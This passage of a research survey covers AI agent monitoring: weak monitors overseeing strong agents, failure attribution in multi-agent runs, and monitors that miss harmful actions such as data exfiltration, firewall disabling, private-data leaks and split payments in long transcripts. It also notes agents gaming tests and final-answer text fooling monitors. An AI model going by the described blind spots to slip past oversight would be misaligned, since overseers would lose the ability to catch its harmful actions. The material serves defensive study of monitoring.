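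The weak monitor got better at monitoring a strong agent when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped more when it could also read the agent's chain of thought. In the study's main comparisons, which used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reading only the chain of thought worked better than reading only the actions and final answers. Monitors that read everything generally did best. However, every monitor was an OpenAI model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a shared style may have raised the scores for OpenAI's agents.

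The researchers also made the agents easier to read. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it leaves a more informative record, though it uses more computing power overall. Monitors also did better when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and showed the monitors the reasoning behind its replies.

*No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, suggests that the right kind of help depends on the monitor. It compared five models on two types of task, using five strategies that included reading the transcript directly, interrogation, and debate. In a "blind" debate, the model that gives the verdict reads only the debaters' arguments, not the transcript.

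GPT-5 needed no strategy beyond direct reading. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, a large improvement. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, gained less than that from every strategy. A monitor may therefore need considerable ability before these strategies help much, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong agent with a much weaker model. These models are also old, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with its own monitor before choosing a strategy.

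Blind debate had the best average across the five models, which means that judges often did better without the transcript. On tasks that tempted agents to satisfy a test without doing the job, the agents' reasoning could mislead the judges. Both this effect and the gains from reasoning that METR and Guan and colleagues measured are plausible, although they seem to conflict. Reasoning can help a monitor if the agent writes that it is about to cheat, but can mislead the monitor if the agent writes a persuasive justification. During training, Guan and colleagues saw a few cases in which text in an agent's final answer fooled their monitors. They suggest studying whether monitors that read different parts of the record make different mistakes, in which case a developer could combine them. Two copies of one model might then be somewhat useful as checks on each other if one read only the actions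 and the other only the reasoning.

Training can also matter more than general strength. The small AgentForesight monitor outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This comparison used newer models than the others, but it covered only errors that lead a task to fail. A monitor trained this way might do much worse on deliberate misconduct or on a kind of work it had never seen.

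## Finding which agent made the mistake, and when

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a multi-agent system's failure, in order to work out what to repair. It starts after the run has failed, when the whole transcript is available.

Finding which agent made a mistake, and when, is slow work for people. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per run, although most of the runs had no more than ten steps.

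### The decisive step

A run can contain several mistakes, and some of them do no lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues label the decisive error, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. AgentForesight looks for the same error. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps adjust to the correction. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ′ is the same run with one agent's action at step t corrected. The decisive step is the earliest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

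In another invented example, the owner of the online shop asks three agents for March 2026 sales in euros. The shop sold £50,000 of goods that month, and a pound is worth €1.15, so the right answer is €57,500.

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked the researcher for the March 2026 sales, and the analyst to convert them into euros |
| 2 | Researcher | Listed the files in the sales folder |
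| 3 | Researcher | Opened the file for March 2025 and reported sales of £40,000 |
| 4 | Planner | Passed the £40,000 to the analyst |
| 5 | Analyst | Looked up the exchange rate |
| 6 | Analyst | Multiplied the two numbers and wrote €4,600 |
| 7 | Analyst | Noticed the misplaced decimal point and changed the result to €46,000 |
| 8 | Planner | Told the owner that sales were €46,000 |

Step 3 is the decisive step, where the researcher opened the wrong year's file. The analyst made a mistake at step 6 but corrected it, and the planner only passed on the wrong figure.

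The answer can change if a later agent was supposed to check the figure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, so a mistake is not decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If the planner had been told to compare every figure with its source file, the blame would move from the researcher at step 3 to the planner at step 4 under this definition, but would stay with the researcher under the rule in Who&When.

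Both answers are useful, because repairing the researcher would prevent this kind of error, while repairing the planner's check might also catch errors by other agents. A model can be right under one rule and wrong under the other, so accuracy scores from different collections are not directly comparable.

People also disagree when they apply the same rule. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and removed runs that remained unclear. Even so, some of the model answers marked wrong on long runs may be ones a trained person would also have given.

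### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways to use a language model for this job. The simplest is to show it the request and the whole transcript, and ask for the agent, the step and a reason. In the sales example, this takes one call covering all eight steps. The model might well name the right agent, the researcher, but the wrong step, step 2.

Another way is to show the model step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, asking on each call whether the newest step contains an error that could hinder the task. If the model spots the wrong year on the third call, the search ends after the model has read six steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + 3). If it overlooks the wrong year, it may stop at step 6 and identify the analyst's decimal point as the mistake, because it hasn't yet seen the correction in step 7.

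In a binary search, the model first reads all eight steps and picks the half that it thinks contains the decisive mistake. If it picks steps 1 to 4, it reads only those in the second call and again picks a half. If it then picks steps 3 and 4, it chooses between them in the third call. The three calls contain 14 steps' worth of text in total. But the search can't undo a wrong choice, so if the slip at step 6 leads the model to pick steps 5 to 8, it can no longer choose step 3.

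These differences grow with the length of the run. For a run of n steps, the single call reads n steps, binary search about 2n, and the step-by-step method up to n(n + 1)/2. In a 156-step run, binary search reads about 312 steps and the step-by-step method up to 12,246.

### From GPT-4o to Opus 5

The original results on Who&When were poor. With GPT-4o, the single call named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time. The step-by-step method named the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time. These figures are averages over short and long transcripts, with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. On the short transcripts, the single call found the right step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest transcripts, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the right step. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1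 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues found one use for these unreliable verdicts. Across all the transcripts from one system, each method most often blamed the agent that had made the largest number of decisive errors. A developer with many failed runs could therefore learn which agent to improve, even if the verdict on any single run was doubtful.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test with much newer models on part of Who&When. The short transcripts in the collection average about 9 recorded steps and the long ones about 52. (Zheng and colleagues give 29 steps for the long ones, which matches the number of language-model calls that Chen and colleagues counted in them.)

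| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

Opus 5's step accuracy fell from 51% on the short transcripts to 36% on the long ones, but this is not a clean test of the effect of length. The percentages imply that Opus 5 identified the correct step in 32 of 63 short transcripts and 10 of 28 long ones. With so few transcripts, four more correct answers on the long ones would have nearly closed the gap.

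The two sets also come from different systems. For the short transcripts, software assembled a new team of agents for each question. The long ones come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which a coordinator directs specialist agents, such as one that browses the web. With a fixed team, a model can do well by naming the agent most often at fault, which may help explain why Opus 5 named the right agent more often on the long transcripts. In *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the agent most often at fault for each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time.

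A longer transcript also has more steps to choose from. In the original study, random guessing found the right step in 19% of the short transcripts and 4% of the long ones. Opus 5 was about three times as accurate as guessing on the short transcripts and nine times as accurate on the long ones, so the raw percentages may understate how well it reads long transcripts.

### Runs of more than a hundred steps

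*LongRCA Bench* suggests that exact attribution is still difficult in much longer runs. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of Who&When runs but only 3% to 13% of LongRCA runs. The tasks and teams also differ between the two benchmarks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Comparisons within the collection are more informative. All the methods were most accurate on the shortest group of runs, although accuracy did not fall steadily after that. In two of the five task types, travel planning and customer service, every method did worse on the transcripts with the most text than on those with the least. This is better evidence that length matters because the tasks were alike, but harder tasks may still have produced longer transcripts.

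One of the travel runs shows why the search is hard. At around step 73, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected an error in the food and activities budget, but not the hotel cost. A monitor that starts from the wrong total has to trace it back through every step that repeated the figure, and in half of the LongRCA runs, at least 48 steps follow the decisive one.

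The researchers' own method, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution, traces the error explicitly. A model summarises the run section by section and proposes suspicious steps. The software retrieves the original text of those steps and the instructions the agents were given, and a final model call determines whether the error was already in the instructions or arose when an agent carried them out. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the right step in 24.1% of runs. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 30% with this method and 17% when it read the whole transcript in a single call.

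### What the agents had in front of them

Suppose the planner in the sales example asked for the March 2026 figures, but the software cut its message short and the researcher received only "get the March sales". If the transcript recorded only what each agent wrote, the researcher would look careless. A reader would also need a record of what each agent received to find out that the researcher never saw the year.

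Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its transcripts contain only the agents' outputs. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures from three systems. It includes the full input to every step, along with metadata such as each agent's instructions and tools and the system's design.

They then had GPT-4o search these transcripts with tools that could open any step, and removed parts of the record to measure the effect.

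| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between collections because the runs and the model stayed the same. It suggests a developer can improve attribution considerably by keeping a better record, without a stronger monitor. It also means some of the low scores on Who&When are due to missing evidence. However, the test used an old model, and a newer one might be better at inferring what an agent had received.

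In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was also higher when the decisive step came later, rising from 8% in the first third of the run to 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effects of a bad plan may appear only much later, whereas a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

TraceElephant also comes with the software needed to rerun the systems. Chen and colleagues had the model propose up to three suspect steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. They stopped there because they had found that many runs fail even after a correction, often due to faults in the system's design. The test can therefore support a suspicion about a step without proving that the step was decisive.

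### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the relevant information or because they don't use it in their answers. They applied linear probes to the internal activity of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each model read a transcript once, and the researchers took a list of numbers, x, from its internal activity at the end of every step. The probe scored each step as w·x + b, with the weights w and the constant b trained so that faulty steps would score high. The step with the highest score was the probe's prediction of where the mistake occurred.

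For every model, the probes found the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods, on both short and long transcripts. With Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48% of the short transcripts and the best prompting method on 14%. On the long transcripts, the figures were 29% and 7%. On the short transcripts, the probe on this small model was almost as accurate as Opus 5 answering in words.

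Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but their evidence doesn't establish that the model knows. The probes had learned from transcripts with labelled errors, whereas the prompted models had seen no such examples. A probe might therefore pick up general patterns, such as the kind of step at which this team of agents usually fails, even if the model hasn't worked out what went wrong in a particular run.

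The researchers' next experiment, which they call grafting, supports their view somewhat better. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Zheng and colleagues used the labelled transcripts to find heads that concentrated on the faulty step, and separately identified the heads that most influenced the model's answer. When the model read a new transcript, the software picked a step by a vote across the first group of heads and fed that step into the second group.

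Grafting also beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. Qwen 7B rose from 14% to 30% on the short transcripts, but only from 7% to 11% on the long ones. The model's attention thus contained information about useful steps that was missing from its answers, although the researchers still needed labelled examples to find the right heads. The method requires access to a model's internals, so developers who rent a closed model cannot use it. Nobody has yet shown that large current models have the same gap between attention and answers.

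### Cheaper methods

A probe needs only one pass through the transcript and writes no text. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate tool based on a similar idea. A small language model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then processes the sequence in both directions, compares every step with the others, and gives each a score. The score rises when a step departs abruptly from those before it, and early steps get a small bonus because early decisions are often the root cause.

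StepFinder's network was trained on about 4,200 failures that a language model had invented and labelled. On Who&When, it found the right step in 29.6% of the short transcripts and 23.0% of the long ones. GPT-4o's best results in the same study were 20.1% and 7.5%. StepFinder was much less accurate than Opus 5 was in the later test, but that test covered only part of the collection.

StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short transcript, compared with 2.92 seconds for a single GPT-4o call. On the long transcripts it was only slightly faster, at 3.56 seconds against 3.92, because the small language model still has to process all the text. StepFinder gives no reason for its choice, so it is probably most useful for showing a person where to look first. The right step was among its top three in 60% of the short transcripts and 30% of the long ones.

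*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) keeps the large model but gives it less to read. Ordinary code starts from the final result and works backwards through the run, connecting steps where one agent handed work to another or where the same distinctive number, name or quotation appears again. The model then receives the task, a brief overview of the whole run, and the connected steps in detail, with references in place of repeated passages. It chooses the decisive step in a single call.

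In the sales example, the code would keep all the planner's steps because the planner gave the final answer. It would also keep the researcher's step 3, because the planner took over directly from it at step 4.

The table compares CoLFA with other methods, using the model GLM-5.3-Flash. RAFFLES is an older method that proposes and checks answers over several rounds. The token counts are averages per run. The methods received the correct answer to the agents' task on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

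| Method | Who&When, right step | Tokens | LongRCA, right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 9.8% | 8,200 | 1.1% | 52,300 |
| Step by step | 30.4% | 32,000 | 8.3% | 367,800 |
| Binary search | 28.3% | 15,300 | 3.5% | 114,700 |
| RAFFLES | 41.3% | 34,200 | 21.8% | 212,300 |
| CoLFA | 46.7% | 7,100 | 23.6% | 22,000 |

CoLFA's token savings are more impressive than its accuracy gains. On LongRCA, it used about a tenth as many tokens as RAFFLES and was slightly more accurate. On Who&When, its lead over the most accurate rival was small enough that it could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also left Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution out of their comparison, although that method had scored 24.1% on LongRCA with a different model.

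Another experiment tested whether the shorter input itself helped. When GLM-5.3-Flash received the same instructions with the full text of every agent's steps, it used more than twice as many tokens, and its accuracy on LongRCA fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. The extra text seems to have made the step with the mistake harder to find.

The wording of the request can matter even more. On the long Who&When transcripts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right step 3% of the time with the plain single call and 29% of the time with A2P, another single-call method that guides the model's reasoning. It read the same transcripts both times, so their length alone can't explain the 3%.

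In CoLFA, the model can choose only from the steps that the code has kept. In 21% of the LongRCA runs with several agents, those steps did not include the decisive one.

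## Missed actions in very long transcripts

Failure attribution starts from a run that has visibly failed. A monitor reading ordinary work has to detect harmful actions without that clue, and most sessions contain none. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) found that three of the strongest models of the time missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first.

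### From needles to context rot

Researchers first studied the effect of length on documents rather than transcripts. In November 2023, OpenAI had just released a model that could take in 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic had released one that could take in 200,000. Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a long document, then asked the models what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, both models did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was in the middle. The test became known as the needle-in-a-haystack test, and later models scored almost perfectly on it.

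By June 2025, people who used these models every day had noticed that long conversations still went wrong. Willison (2025) recorded a comment on the forum Hacker News whose writer coined the term "context rot" and said the problems began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5.

A month later, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reported tests of 18 models on harder versions of the needle task. The question stayed the same while the amount of surrounding text changed. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the needle had little in common, so a model couldn't simply match words. Near-misses, such as a tip from a professor when the question asked for one from a classmate, also lowered accuracy more in longer texts.

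In another experiment, which is closer to monitoring, Chroma asked models 306 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Every model did clearly worse with the full history of about 113,000 tokens than with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered that the history gave no dates for two gardening events, although the dates were there. Models that reasoned before answering did better with both inputs, but the gap remained.

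The result suited Chroma's business, which sells software that picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But Chroma published its code, and Martin and Roger later found a similar decline in a different task. Chroma did not explain why the decline happens, and all the models it tested are now old.

### The test with 800,000 harmless tokens

Martin and Roger made long transcripts by joining shorter ones. They took the harmless parts from a real user's work with Claude Code and added harmful material in two ways.

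The simpler test added a harmful command to one that the agent had already run. The added command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a program. Monitors could easily recognise these attacks in a short transcript.

The harder test used complete runs from a collection called MonitorBench, in which an agent disables a firewall while doing other work. Martin and Roger put harmless sessions before such a run, or both before and after it. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same collection. In its sample of 550 harmful runs, the average run had about 27 tool calls, which returned about 27,500 characters in total, or perhaps 7,000 tokens. An extra 800,000 tokens would probably make such a transcript more than fifty times as long.

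The monitor read the whole joined transcript and answered true or false, using the prompt that Martin and Roger had adjusted to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts. The prompt listed kinds of harm, told the model to be suspicious but balanced, and described legitimate work that it should not flag.

The tests covered Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at several levels of reasoning effort. The 2-to-30-fold increase comes from the firewall runs that began with harmless work. In the simpler test, all three models also did much worse on long transcripts than on short ones, and none caught every attack.

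A monitor's miss rate can increase thirtyfold only if it originally missed about 3% of cases or less, since it can't miss more than 100%. A monitor whose miss rate doubles from 30% to 60% is also less reliable on long transcripts than one whose rate rises tenfold, from 2% to 20%. For developers, the miss rate at the length of their own sessions is therefore more useful than the multiple.

Martin and Roger didn't measure the false-positive rate precisely, and they warn that this makes comparisons between the three models less reliable than comparisons of one model at different lengths. A monitor might miss more harmful actions in long sessions because it can no longer tell harmful sessions from harmless ones, or because length raises its threshold for flagging, which a stricter prompt could partly correct. True-or-false verdicts can't separate these explanations very well, but comparing the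 AUC of suspicion scores at each length could.

### Where the action stands in the transcript

The monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript, as did the models Kamradt tested in 2023. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall run and 100,000 after it, a monitor that gave its verdict without first reasoning caught only 5% of cases. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also fell, but by much less.

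Chroma found no notable effect of position when it placed its needle in 11 different positions. The tasks may explain the difference in results. Chroma's question told the model what to look for, so the model could search for it anywhere. A monitor has only a general description of harm and must check every command against it, including hundreds that look much like the harmful one.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

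More reasoning usually raised recall, but not reliably. Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning allowance when given one. A larger allowance didn't improve GPT-5.4's recall on the firewall runs preceded by harmless work.

Martin and Roger also tried checking at several points in the session. At each check, the monitor read the session from the beginning up to a particular action and gave a verdict. More frequent checks caught more attacks, because a check was then likely to come soon after the harmful action. Checking this way removes the text that follows an action but leaves all the text before it, and in the firewall runs, earlier text alone was enough to cause misses. Extra checks also cost money and give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

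The monitors could identify an inserted command if the transcript stopped immediately after it. Evidently they could judge the command but had trouble noticing it once a lot of other text had followed. Martin and Roger therefore tried another remedy. After every tool call, they inserted a reminder to look for harmful actions. With these reminders, the monitors caught more of the obvious attacks.

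The reminders didn't help with the firewall runs when there were 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Perhaps a monitor has to connect several steps to recognise the harm, in which case a reminder to look at the latest step would add little. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, but it shows that a remedy can work on a planted line and fail on a more realistic run.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, ran into the same difficulty. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of about 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of data:

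- **Planted commands.** The training transcripts were real sessions with a harmful line added. GPT-4.1 became much better at finding similar lines, but its improvement on the firewall runs was not statistically significant.
- **Artificial logs.** Software generated records such as a company's spending approvals, along with a policy that set out who needed permission for what. Training on these helped slightly with planted lines and made the model worse on the firewall runs. A wider variety of logs didn't help.

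The gain on planted lines suggests that models can read long transcripts somewhat better than they do with an ordinary prompt. But Martin and Roger thought the training had mostly made GPT-4.1 more alert to commands that looked out of place. They did not consider either dataset good enough to train a monitor for real use.

### How far the results carry over

A transcript made by joining separate sessions differs from a record of one long piece of work. The harmless sessions have nothing to do with the firewall, so the change of subject might make the harmful run stand out, or the amount of unrelated work might make the monitor less likely to flag it. In a real session, the earlier text could contain an instruction that explains or forbids the action. GovAI similarly argues that constructed attacks in tests at AI companies are informative only if they resemble real ones.

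Real runs can also become easier to judge as they grow, because the agent leaves more evidence. In one test in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), longer runs were generally easier to monitor. Those runs were longer because the agent did more, whereas Martin and Roger added text unrelated to the harm. Both findings can be true, since a long session may well contain more evidence and more clutter.

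In Martin and Roger's tests, each harmful action occupied a short stretch of the transcript. The two researchers expect harm spread over many steps to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

The three models are also no longer the newest, but at least one was still in use after the study. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a company document covering February to July, lists Opus 4.6 as one of Anthropic's two offline monitors. Opus 4.6 read only what the agent had just written, so its inputs were probably much shorter than those in the test.

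No one seems to have rerun the test on models from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from a retrieval test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must find the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, reports a score of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra over the same range.

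That is a large improvement, and newer monitors probably miss fewer obvious actions than GPT-5.4 did, but the retrieval scores can't show how many fewer. Opus 4.6 had already scored 76% at a million tokens, yet it missed more harmful actions as transcripts grew. MRCR also specifies which item to retrieve, whereas a monitor has to find harmful actions without being told which ones to look for.

Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) had seven open-weight models repeat operations such as sorting and looking up values through a long input. Performance fell by 62.8% as the context grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, those models had to produce long outputs, while a monitor can give a one-word verdict.

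In *LongSocialBench* (2026), 18 models answered questions about long online discussions, and accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points for each extra thousand tokens. The models scored about 28 points below people, and length explained little of the gap. When Claude Opus 4.7 was pointed to the relevant comments and still made mistakes, it had usually applied the question's criterion too broadly or too narrowly.

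Monitors make mistakes on short transcripts too. Kucukkurt and Elasky tested six newer monitors on their 550 harmful and 550 harmless runs, with no added text. Kimi K3 had the highest overall accuracy, catching 85.8% of the harmful runs and flagging 2.4% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 92.5% of the harmful runs but flagged 31.5% of the harmless ones. Even a monitor that did equally well on longer transcripts would therefore miss a substantial share of the harmful runs in this collection.

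### Stable averages and changed answers

Irrelevant text can change some models' individual answers while barely changing their average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of quiz questions. Across four sets of questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

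Many individual questions changed much more. For each question i, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often the model was right without the extra text and how often it was right with it, and called the difference Δᵢ. The ordinary average of Δᵢ lets gains and losses cancel out. Their instability measure averages the size of each change and ignores its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

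Suppose that, out of 100 questions, two go from always right to always wrong and two others go from always wrong to always right. Average accuracy doesn't change at all, but instability is 4%. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points on average and had an instability of 4.6%. On the tenth of questions where the extra text did the most harm, its accuracy fell by 26.2 points. (The last two figures include a correction for the random variation that appears when a model answers the same question repeatedly.)

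Changes in a monitor's results could be serious even if they cancel out in the average. If longer sessions cause it to miss one data theft but correctly clear one harmless session it would otherwise have flagged, its overall accuracy stays the same. A developer who tests only overall accuracy would not see the problem.

Even ten meaningless tokens of filler made answers somewhat less stable, and more filler generally had a larger effect. Which questions were affected also depended on the amount of filler. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated fairly well with those caused by 100 tokens (0.59) but hardly at all with those caused by 10,000 (0.08). A monitor's mistakes on short transcripts may therefore be a poor guide to which cases it will miss in long ones.

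Filler made of earlier questions and answers from the same quiz produced more instability than random words or web pages, perhaps because it looked more like the task. Harmless commands in a transcript similarly resemble the harmful ones.

Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but raising its reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions. *Classifier Context Rot* similarly reports that the benefit of reasoning is uneven.

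Zhang and colleagues found that different models changed their answers on different questions, and on one large set the average correlation between models was zero. If the same is true of monitoring, a second model might catch some of the actions that length causes the first to miss. That is a guess, because the study used quiz questions and much less text than a long transcript. Each question was also self-contained, whereas a monitor has to find its evidence in a long input.

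### What a single transcript can't reveal

Some misconduct would escape even a monitor that read every token perfectly. For example, a customer of the online shop might ask its agent which delivery address the shop has on file, and the agent might reply with an ordinary street address. If the address belongs to somebody else, the agent has leaked private data, but the transcript looks the same as if the answer were right.

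Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well any monitor can do in such cases. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that a monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves. Guessing gives 50%. If A₀ is the chance that the monitor approves a clean session and A₁ the chance that it approves a leak, then:

balanced accuracy = ½(A₀ + 1 − A₁) = ½ + ½(A₀ − A₁)

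The difference A₀ − A₁ can't exceed the total variation distance, TV, which measures how differently clean and leaking sessions are distributed. TV is 0 when the two kinds of session have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½TV. At a TV of 0.4, for example, no monitor can exceed 70% balanced accuracy.

Xu tested nine older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they scored about 50%, the best they could do. When TV was 1, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 60.9%. For seven of the models, adding one instruction to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of the shortfall came from the models not being told what to check.

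When the transcript lacks the evidence, a developer has to get it elsewhere. Xu reran the same request after changing the other customer's private data. If the stated address also changed, the address must have come from that customer's data. The table shows the monitors' balanced accuracy with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
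|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (told to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the correct value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run did not help the models because they mostly repeated the value they had already seen. They also chose "cannot verify" only 12.6% of the time when Xu offered it as an answer to cases that nobody could decide.

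To use a second run, the developer must be able to repeat the request under controlled conditions, and an agent may word its reply differently each time. A monitor that compared only the requested value raised few false alarms but caught 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When it blocked any difference, it caught 90.4% of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

Xu then embedded the customer's data in the middle of artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Monitors given one transcript scored at chance at every length, so their failure was not due to length. When given two runs and the comparison rule, five of seven models held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. Both are old models, but they had been nearly perfect on short sessions, so their short-session scores did not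 predict the drop.

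## Losing track of goals and rules

A monitor can't detect some violations from the action alone, such as the deletion of a test that the shop's owner wanted left unchanged. To catch them, it has to keep track of what the user asked for, which rules apply and what the agent has done so far, and compare them. Catching a command that sends private data to an outside address requires much less tracking, because the command looks suspicious by itself.

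Checking an action against a rule is fairly easy when the two are side by side. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions over many turns, checked its language-model judges by showing them one rule and one short answer at a time. The judges were reliable, though better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. In a long transcript, a monitor first has to find both the rule and the action, then connect them.

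### Bank transfers in longer transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed et al., 2026) tests how length affects this kind of monitoring. The researchers started with a bank-transfer task from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests for monitors. In the task, a user asks an agent to read her emails, work out how much she owes each of her friends, and pay them. These runs usually take 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to produce transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, and planted one of four violations near the beginning, middle or end.

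| Violation | What the transcript establishes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | The user gives a friend's email address | Pays an address that differs by one letter |
| Wrong person | The user wants to pay the logistics lead, and a file names Jake | Pays Olivia |
| Split payment | One large payment is prohibited | Makes several smaller payments, far apart |
| Wrong budget | The user allows payments only for the resort | Uses money set aside for dining |

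Each harmful transcript had a harmless partner, which the researchers made by removing the planted actions or correcting the swapped detail. The monitor read a whole transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of harmful runs − mean score of harmless runs

For example, if harmful runs average 3.8 and harmless ones 2.1, the gap is 1.7. A gap of zero means the scores don't distinguish the two on average, and a negative gap means the harmless runs look worse.

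According to the abstract, standard monitors scored harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones above 30,000 tokens. The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are milder, with the gap between the two shrinking to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. The reversal may therefore not hold for every model or kind of violation.

Length also can't explain all of the failures. The gap shrank most for wrong addresses and split payments, but it was small at every length for the wrong person and the wrong budget. The prompt may be partly responsible, because under its instructions actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. A monitor that followed those instructions might well treat a payment from the wrong budget as acceptable. The split-payment result is also hard to interpret, because added searches made up only 6% of the longest split-payment transcripts, compared with more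 than half for the other violations. Those transcripts must therefore have differed in some other way too.

The gap is zero if a monitor gives every run a 4, but also if it gives every run a 1, so a developer needs to see both averages to tell whether the monitor is paranoid.

The harmless partners are still essential, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed with a simulated support desk. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs and gave a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them. It had received the same text for the clean runs, so its apparent recall was really its false-positive rate. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs. A monitor that flags more long transcripts, whether harmful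 or not, could likewise seem to have excellent recall if nobody tested it on harmless ones.

### The ledger

Yang and colleagues tried to restore the gap by splitting the monitor's work into two calls:

1. A model reads the whole transcript and fills in a short form, the ledger. For the wrong person, it records the role that the user named, the person who holds that role and the person the agent paid. For the wrong budget, it quotes the user's restriction and describes what the agent did. For split payments, it lists each recipient and amount, and counts the payments.
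2. A model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

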